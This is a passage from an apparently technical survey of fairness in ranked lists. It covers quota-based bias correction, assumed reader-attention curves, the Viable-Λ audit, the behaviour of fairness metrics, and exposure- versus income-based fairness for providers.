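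A second result avoids this by assuming that both groups' true values come from the same distribution. In an unbiased ranking, the minority's expected share of every top segment then equals its share of the pool. With three minority members in a pool of ten, their average positions are 2.75, 5.5 and 8.25. The list chosen earlier to suit a patient reader, with positions 3, 5 and 8, nearly matches these averages.

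If the values are also spread uniformly, a quota equal to the minority's share of the pool recovers nearly all the lost quality in long lists, and setting it doesn't require knowing β. The proof requires the top position's share of attention to shrink towards zero as the list grows. This happens with the logarithmic curve but not with the geometric one, where the first position keeps a share of about λ however long the list is. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a quota recovers the lost quality when readers are hurried.

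Celis and colleagues also consider asking interviewers to correct their own scores, or rescaling the scores afterwards. Anti-bias training has had limited success. Rescaling requires an estimate of β and fails if an interviewer deliberately gives one group extremely low scores, whereas a quota still works.

#### The exam data again

Simulations with the 2009 IIT exam supported the theory. Celis and colleagues treated scores drawn from the exam's distributions as true values, reduced the women's scores by a chosen factor and ranked 100 people out of 1,000. Quotas up to the women's share of the pool raised the true quality of the list, and the best quotas brought it close to the maximum. Without bias, quotas lowered quality only slightly unless they were very strict. These results show that quotas can undo a bias the researchers put in, but not that the real scores were biased in this way.

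A second simulation assumed that the exam understated women's ability. The researchers raised the women's scores by about 7.6% on a shifted scale, so that their average matched the men's. Quotas between 11% and 19.4% then improved the average true quality of the admitted students, with the best result at 15%. Displacing applicants to meet a quota therefore helped correct the exam's error up to about 15%, but raising the quota further reduced the gain and eventually lowered quality. Women were about 25% of exam takers, so a fully proportional quota would have been too high even under this assumption. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out than men's, which leaves fewer women at the very top even when the averages are equal.

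In 2018 the IITs instead limited the harm to individuals by adding seats for women, without taking any from men, until women made up at least 14% of each major. In the simulation, this scheme admitted students of lower average quality than a quota that filled the same number of seats. Rankings can't use this approach, because readers' attention is fixed and a list has only one first position.

#### Replies

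The model's assumption that bias is uniform is its weakest point. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* argues that unconscious bias is unlikely to be systematic, so a single factor for a whole group may not describe real scores. Its method therefore does not compare scores between groups and keeps only the order within each group. It draws at random how many places each group gets, with every permitted number equally likely, and then randomly assigns positions to the groups.

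Suppose the ten candidates compete for five places, and the quota allows one or two minority members. Half of the lists then have one and half have two, so each position goes to a minority member 30% of the time. E comes first in 30% of the lists and A in 70%, however their scores compare. Displacement has no meaning here because there is no overall merit ranking. But if E were much weaker than A, the employer would be worse off in 30% of the lists because the method ignores that information. The method also assumes that scores within a group are reliable, which many people who distrust the scores would not accept.

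Biased scores also distort fairness measures. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) analyzes how bias against a group changes both ranking quality and merit-based fairness measures, and proposes a correction. In the ten-candidate example, dividing attention in proportion to the program's relevance scores gives the minority 25.5%. If β is 0.8, the minority's share based on true relevance is 30.0%, the same as under attention parity. A list that gave the minority 25.5% would pass the test with the program's scores but fail it with the true values.

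The same problem affects the tests of underranking. Gorantla and colleagues used credit and COMPAS scores as the merit ranking, although they cite findings that the credit scores are biased against young adults and the COMPAS scores against Black people and women. They acknowledge that a true merit ranking may be debatable or unavailable. García-Soriano and Bonchi cite Celis and colleagues' result as one justification for quotas, but count every place a person drops from the biased ranking as a loss to that person. If the quota corrects a bias, part of the men's 186 places is an advantage they should not have had.

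Later work has not settled the question. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues assume that group membership should not influence anyone's position, and they treat any significant deviation from a random draw as a sign of unfairness. Under that assumption, the neutral baseline is a random mix of the groups, and the merit ranking needs to be justified. Zehlike and colleagues note that most methods that take merit into account accept the score as given, although what counts as merit depends on one's worldview and idea of equal opportunity.

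A figure for underranking or expected loss shows who moves and how far, but not whether the move is unjust. Judging that requires evidence from outside the ranking, such as how well people with equal scores from different groups later do the job. Even a good estimate of the bias β would describe the group as a whole, so if the bias varied from person to person, a quota would push some people below their true positions while correcting the positions of others.

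The correction and its cost take effect only if readers act on the new order. Celis and colleagues warn that a hiring manager who is biased against a group can decline to hire its members, whatever the ranking. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* cites an earlier study which found that employers' persistent gender preferences reduced the effect of fair ranking algorithms.

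## When the assumed attention is wrong

An operator who builds a fair list has to guess how steeply readers' attention falls down the list. If the guess is wrong, the groups get shares of attention the operator did not intend. The table shows the minority's share for four of the lists calculated earlier for the ten candidates, when readers are patient, hurried or very hurried. The target is 30%.

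| Minority positions | Built for | Share at λ = 0.1 | Share at λ = 0.5 | Share at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 9 | λ = 0.1 | 30.1% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| 3, 5, 8 | λ = 0.1 | 29.9% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| 2, 5, 10 | λ = 0.1 | 29.8% | 28.3% | 9.0% |
| 2, 5, 6 | λ = 0.5 | 33.0% | 29.7% | 9.0% |

The second list has the better nDCG, 0.994, but a hurried reader gives its minority items only 16% of their attention. The third list has a slightly lower nDCG, 0.989, but stays within two points of the target for both kinds of reader. An operator who knows only that λ is between 0.1 and 0.5 should probably choose the third list. None of the four lists works at λ = 0.9.

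### Searching for a curve that makes the list fair

Outside auditors have a harder time than operators because they rarely have click data. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore propose a test, Viable-Λ, that checks whether at least one plausible attention curve would make the list fair, rather than assuming a single curve.

1. The auditor records each item's group, using a probability where the group is uncertain.
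2. The auditor chooses a family of curves, such as the geometric one, and a range of λ that is believable for the site.
3. For each λ in that range, a program computes the group's attention share and its distance from the target, which is usually the group's proportion of the list.
4. The program divides this distance by the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the target and n the length of the list.
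5. If no λ brings the result below a chosen limit, such as one standard error, the list is unfair. If some λ does, the auditor asks whether real readers behave that way.

The last step of the paper's formal definition is contradictory. Under it, a list is unfair if no λ makes it fair and the λ that makes it fair matches real behaviour. The introduction gives the sensible version, in which a list is also unfair if the only attention curves that make it fair don't match how people read.

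The test can't detect much with only ten candidates, because the standard error is 14.5 percentage points and any share between 15.5% and 44.5% is within one standard error of the target. The merit ranking stays within one standard error for every λ up to about 0.22, and within two up to about 0.65, where the minority gets 1% of the attention.

The test's result depends heavily on the range of λ, because the target proportions come from the list itself. When attention is flat, every item gets the same weight and each group receives exactly its proportion, so any list passes if the auditor allows λ close enough to 0. A list can fail only if the auditor rules out very patient readers. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore suggest narrowing the range with background knowledge or a small study of how many results people view.

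Sometimes an auditor can settle the direction of a bias without any curve. With c(k) as the number of minority items in the top k and w(k) as the weight of position k, the earlier formula for quotas gives

minority's attention share − p = Σ (c(k) − p × k) × (w(k) − w(k + 1)), summed over k from 1 to n

If the minority's count never exceeds its proportional number in any top segment, no term is positive for any attention curve that never rises down the list. For example, the merit ranking of the ten candidates has no minority candidate in the top four, one in the top seven and two in the top nine, always fewer than 30%. Readers therefore give the minority too little attention, or exactly enough if their attention is flat. When the count is above the proportional number in some segments and below it in others, whether the minority gets too much or too little attention depends on the curve.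 In the second list in the table, the minority has one item in the top three, where its proportional number is 0.9, and still only one in the top four, where it is 1.2.

### Three trials

Sapiezynski and colleagues tried the test on three datasets. They present the trials as demonstrations of the method and do not claim that any of the services is biased.

#### Résumé searches

The first set came from a résumé search engine. Other researchers had searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, which gave 692 non-empty lists, and the trial used the 412 lists with at least 100 candidates. Each candidate had a probability of being male, estimated from their first name. The trial used these probabilities directly and kept the 8% of candidates with ambiguous names, whom the earlier researchers had dropped.

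With the stricter limit of one standard error, about 92% of the lists could be fair for some λ. About 6% favoured men and 3% favoured women at every λ (the figures are rounded). With the looser limit of two standard errors, every list could be fair for some λ.

It is unclear how much we can conclude about the site from this. The paper gives 10% to 50% of a list as a reasonable range for how much a recruiter views, which for 100 candidates means a λ between 0.1 and 0.02. Even if the site had shuffled its candidates without regard to gender, about 8% of lists of 100 would miss the stricter limit at λ = 0.02, because attention-weighted shares vary by chance. The observed failure rate of 8% is close to that.

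The looser limit misses serious bias. Suppose half of 100 candidates are women, none of them is in the first ten positions, and they are spread evenly over the other 90. At λ = 0.02 the women get 43.8% of the attention, which is within two standard errors (10 points) of 50%, so the list passes.

The direction of the failures is more informative. At every λ in the chart, women were under-represented in more lists than men were, whereas random shuffling would not favour either group.

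#### Dating profiles

The second trial used the 672 lists of 100 dating profiles described earlier and judged each one separately. At every λ, most lists could count as fair. Among the rest, more gave Black profiles too little attention than too much when attention fell steeply down the list. When users saw about 30% to 45% of the results, more gave Black profiles too much. With the flattest attention, too much and too little were about equally common.

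The paper mistakenly equates the steepest curves with the "smallest value of the λ-parameter". In the geometric model, a small λ means flat attention, as the paper states in its third trial. The chart's settings range from users who see 10% of the results to users who see half, and the steepest curves are at the 10% setting, where λ is largest.

The paper's explanation also makes sense only on this reading. White profiles held the first position in 54% of the lists but made up 48% of the profiles shown. In most of the other high positions, Black profiles appeared more often than their share. The first position dominates only when attention drops steeply down the list, so white profiles' advantage there outweighs the positions below it only in that case.

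The choice of target mattered at least as much as the attention curve. When the target was 13%, the share of Black profiles in the whole pool, the test showed that the service clearly over-represented them. Most single lists could be fair if the target was instead 16%, the share in the average list. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that the service may be showing Black profiles more often on purpose, to make up for the fewer clicks they get. If so, testing against the 13% target would count that correction as bias.

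#### Political search results

The third trial used the first page of results for 1,443 searches and had no protected group. Each website has a score based on which registered voters shared links to it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democratic voters shared it to 1 if only Republican voters did. The lean of a page is the average score of its results, weighted by attention.

The results for "financial regulation" were neutral at every λ. The results for "obamacare continue" leaned Republican when attention was flat, because they included three very conservative sites. But the first result and three of the first four leaned liberal, so the page leaned liberal for a reader who looked mainly at the top. Almost all of the results for "medicare reform" came from Democratic-leaning sites, but the top one was strongly conservative, so the page shifted toward conservative for such a reader.

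Even on a simple page, the choice of λ can change the sign of the lean. Suppose the first of ten results scores 0.6 and the other nine score −0.2. The page's lean is −0.08 at λ = 0.1 and 0.20 at λ = 0.5, and the sign changes at about λ = 0.23.

Sapiezynski and colleagues picked these three searches because they illustrate the point best, so the trial shows that such reversals happen but not how often. The scores are also assigned to whole websites, so a conservative column on a mostly liberal news site would count as liberal.

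### How fairness measures react

The same problem affects the scores that researchers use to compare ranking systems. Raj and Ekstrand compared how different measures ordered the systems in four sets of results: book recommendations from four systems for 5,000 users, and three scholarly search tasks from shared evaluations, with 14, 23 and 5 systems. The measures reached no clear consensus, and those that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss, which compares exposure with that of an ideal ranker, and AWRF with equal exposure for both groups as its target.

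That experiment cannot isolate the effect of the attention curve, because the measures also differ in their targets and in how they use relevance. In their later grid study, Raj and Ekstrand report that a fuller version of the comparison found the measures sensitive to the choice of browsing model. An operator who switches measures may also switch from a logarithmic to a geometric curve without noticing.

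#### Columns and grids

The grid study kept the data and the measures the same but changed the assumed pattern of reader attention. Four recommendation programs suggested books to 5,000 users, and the researchers measured how fairly the lists treated male and female authors, first in a single column and then in a grid with five columns.

The layout changed the four programs' AWRF scores but not their order. Switching from the geometric to the cascade model did change that order. Expected exposure loss changed more with the layout, especially when the model let readers skip rows. The researchers also reordered some lists to make them fair in a single column and then displayed them as grids. With geometric attention, AWRF hardly changed, but the same lists could look unfair when measured by expected exposure loss, depending on the browsing model.

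Screen width also affected the metrics. When Raj and Ekstrand narrowed the grid from ten columns to three, AWRF changed a lot if the items that no longer fitted moved to the next row, while expected exposure loss was steadier.

For the ten candidates, the merit ranking gives the minority 3.9% of the attention in a grid of five columns, using the model where attention gets a boost at the start of each row and the study's default settings. If a phone re-wraps the same list into two columns, there are five rows instead of two, so attention is boosted more often and falls more slowly. The minority's share rises to 10.9%, although the ranking is the same.

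#### Scores that hide a buried minority

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) listed 13 properties that a measure of group fairness might need and checked 11 measures against them in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*. For example, a measure should show which group is at a disadvantage, a swap near the top should change the score more than a swap near the bottom, and lists of different lengths should have comparable scores.

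AWRF has only one of the properties, a fixed range of possible scores. Schumacher and colleagues give an example of a six-item list in which the groups alternate and the protected group's target is 44%. Swapping the last two items changes the score almost six times as much as swapping the third and fourth. The score measures distance from the target, so it barely changes when a large change in attention moves a group from just below its target to just above it.

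Small minorities fare worst. Almost all the measures give a score closer to perfect when the minority is at the bottom of the list than when the majority is. The table shows this effect for AWRF, where a perfect score is 1, with ten minority items in a list of 100.

| Minority positions | Share, logarithmic curve | Score | Share, λ = 0.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last ten | 7% | 0.998 | under 0.01% | 0.948 |
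| First ten | 22% | 0.981 | 65% | 0.746 |

With the logarithmic curve, the worst possible list for the minority gets a nearly perfect score. With the geometric curve, its score drops to 0.948, which is still high for a list that gives a tenth of the items almost no attention. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the logarithmic discount is a large part of why scores are hard to compare between lists. The only measure that passed their tests for comparing lists of different lengths and group sizes uses no attention curve. It counts how often the minority item ranks higher among all pairs of one minority and one majority item. This means a swap at the bottom counts as much as one at the top, and the measure works only when the list includes every candidate.

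Another weakness of merit-based measures is that they can change when the same number is added to every relevance score, even though the order of the items stays the same. In two of five Wikipedia searches, this turned a result that favoured the protected group into one that disfavoured it. The ten candidates' scores give the minority a proportional share of 25.5%, but adding 1 to each score raises it to 28.1%. Many programs routinely rescale scores, so a fairness verdict can change by accident.

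#### Which inequality counts

Even with a fixed attention curve, the order of the methods can depend on the formula for inequality. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, measure how unevenly exposure is spread over providers, such as breweries or game publishers, with the generalized entropy index from welfare economics. For M providers with exposures e₁, e₂ and so on, and mean exposure ē, it is

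GEI(α) = Σ [(eⱼ/ē)^α − 1] / (M × α × (α − 1))

with separate formulas for α = 0 and α = 1. It is 0 when everyone gets the same. A low α puts the weight on providers who get very little, and a high α on those who get a great deal.

Suppose there are ten providers. In one system, nine share the exposure equally and the tenth gets none. In another, one provider gets three times the average and the other nine share the rest equally. At α = 2, the first system looks fairer (0.06 against 0.22). At α = 0, the second does, because the formula gives infinite unfairness when any provider has no exposure. The researchers avoid the infinity by adding a tiny amount to every provider's exposure, which gives 2.67 for the first system and 0.12 for the second.

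One study compared eight fairness methods on data about computer games, shopping and beer, using two recommenders. On the beer data with one recommender, three of the methods that reorder finished lists were each the best of that group in some settings. At α = 2, SDRO, which changes the training instead, did better than all the reordering methods.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
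| FairRec | 1.44 | 1.57 | 2.28 | 13.10 |
| ElasticRank | 10.81 | 2.08 | 2.16 | 8.58 |
| PMMF | 11.72 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 8.01 |

FairRec is the best of the three at avoiding breweries that nobody sees and the worst at keeping breweries from dominating. The very large values at α = 0 depend on the tiny amount added to each exposure. With the paper's setting, a brewery with no exposure contributes about 27.6 before averaging, so a value of 11.72 mainly means that roughly two in five breweries got no exposure.

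The order did not always change. On the game data, one method was best at all four values of α for each recommender. Li and colleagues used the logarithmic curve throughout, so a different attention model could cause reversals beyond those they found.

### Whether readers respond as the model predicts

All of these calculations assume that attention to each position stays the same when the list is reordered, but reordering might change how people read. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who didn't know their Google results had been rearranged still tended to click at the top, although some shifted attention further down. The position-based model therefore seems roughly right.

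As a remedy, they suggest that the operator measure λ, reorder the list to reach parity, and repeat once readers have adjusted. Suppose λ is 0.5 at first and the operator puts the minority in positions 2, 5 and 6. Recruiters find the second name less convincing than before and read further, so λ falls to 0.3 and the minority's share of attention rises from 29.7% to 34.2%. The operator then moves the minority to positions 2, 5 and 10, which lowers its share to 30.3%. If λ stays at 0.3, the ranking has settled.

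Repeatedly re-estimating attention and re-ranking is not guaranteed to settle on one list. If readers react strongly to each change, the operator could alternate between two lists, each suited to how readers behave when shown the other. The paper does not test this loop. Each round also needs a new estimate of λ from swaps or comparisons of ranking programs, which takes many clicks. A large shopping site can collect enough, but an employer with one vacancy cannot.

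Readers can also give a candidate attention and still not choose them. Suppose the minority gets 30% of a recruiter's attention, but the recruiter is half as likely to interview a minority candidate as an equally good majority candidate given the same attention. The minority then gets 17.6% of the interviews, and would need 46% of the attention to get 30% of them. No attention curve includes this discount, because it arises after readers look.

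There is little evidence from real hiring on this point. The published results of LinkedIn's 2018 experiment cannot settle it because they do not split recruiters' messages by gender. In the earlier study, employers' persistent gender preferences weakened the effect of fair ranking, which suggests that at least some readers apply the discount. Its size probably varies between jobs and employers, so an operator could not correct for it with a single number.

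Sapiezynski and colleagues draw a lesson from research on judges who use risk scores, which found that auditing the algorithm alone misses how people use it. Their own test captures only part of that use, because it models where people look but not whom they pick.

### Attention and income

Some researchers argue that attention is the wrong thing to share out, because providers care about what it brings them. For example, Li and colleagues' rule in *Beyond Exposure*, described earlier, makes each item's total income, instead of its exposure, proportional to its relevance.

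Suppose two equally relevant restaurants share 100 views, and one earns €2 per view and the other €1. With 50 views each, they earn €100 and €50. To equalize their income, the platform must give the first 33 views and the second 67, so each earns about €67. Total income falls from €150 to €133, and the restaurant that earns less per view gets twice as many views as the other.

Whether that is fair depends on why the second restaurant earns less. If its views came at quiet times, it has a good claim to compensation. If its food is overpriced or its photographs are poor, equal income rewards those faults. The definition accounts for such differences only through the relevance score, which may not capture them.

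The experiments can't show how often this matters. The researchers took real income patterns from 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 shop products but assigned them arbitrarily to documents in web-search datasets, so a document's income per view had nothing to do with its content. The algorithm also received the correct income per view at each moment, which a real platform would have to estimate.

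Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that providers also want different things. A new brand may want to be seen, while an established one wants sales. Each provider g therefore has a value vₑ for a view and a value v_b for a purchase, and an item with relevance r at a position with examination probability p brings it an expected gain of

p × (vₑ + r × v_b)

Each provider agrees on a target with the platform, and the ranking is fair if the ratio of total gain to target is the same for every provider. With vₑ = 1, v_b = 0 and average relevance as the target, this becomes ordinary fairness of exposure.

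In simulations on four sets of shopping, business and beer reviews, methods that aimed for fair exposure did very badly on this standard. On data about musical instruments, the best of them had an unfairness of about 4,000, compared with 0.10 for the method that Tu and colleagues propose. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers drew every provider's values and target at random and the exposure methods had no access to them. A crude rule that always picks the provider furthest behind its target, and then that provider's most relevant item, reached 0.13, and it beat the new method on the beer dataset.

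The targets are the weak point of this approach. Tu and colleagues suggest that negotiation could protect disadvantaged providers from very low revenue, or could let merchants who pay higher promotional fees expect more. In the second case, a ranking could count as fair even if its top positions were sold to the highest bidder. Their random targets are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, which would give about 2% of providers a negative target unless the researchers truncated the distribution.

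Measuring income instead of attention still requires an accurate attention curve. Both papers compute exposure from a fixed logarithmic curve. Under the curve in *Beyond Exposure*, the fifth position gets 39% as much exposure as the first. For readers with λ = 0.5, the true figure is 6%, so the platform would overstate the fifth item's income relative to the first by a factor of about six.

A shop that records its sales could avoid errors in assumed attention by using sellers' actual income. But income also depends on prices, photographs and buyers' prejudices. If buyers avoid sellers from one group, equalising attention would leave those sellers with lower income, and equalising income would mean giving them more attention.
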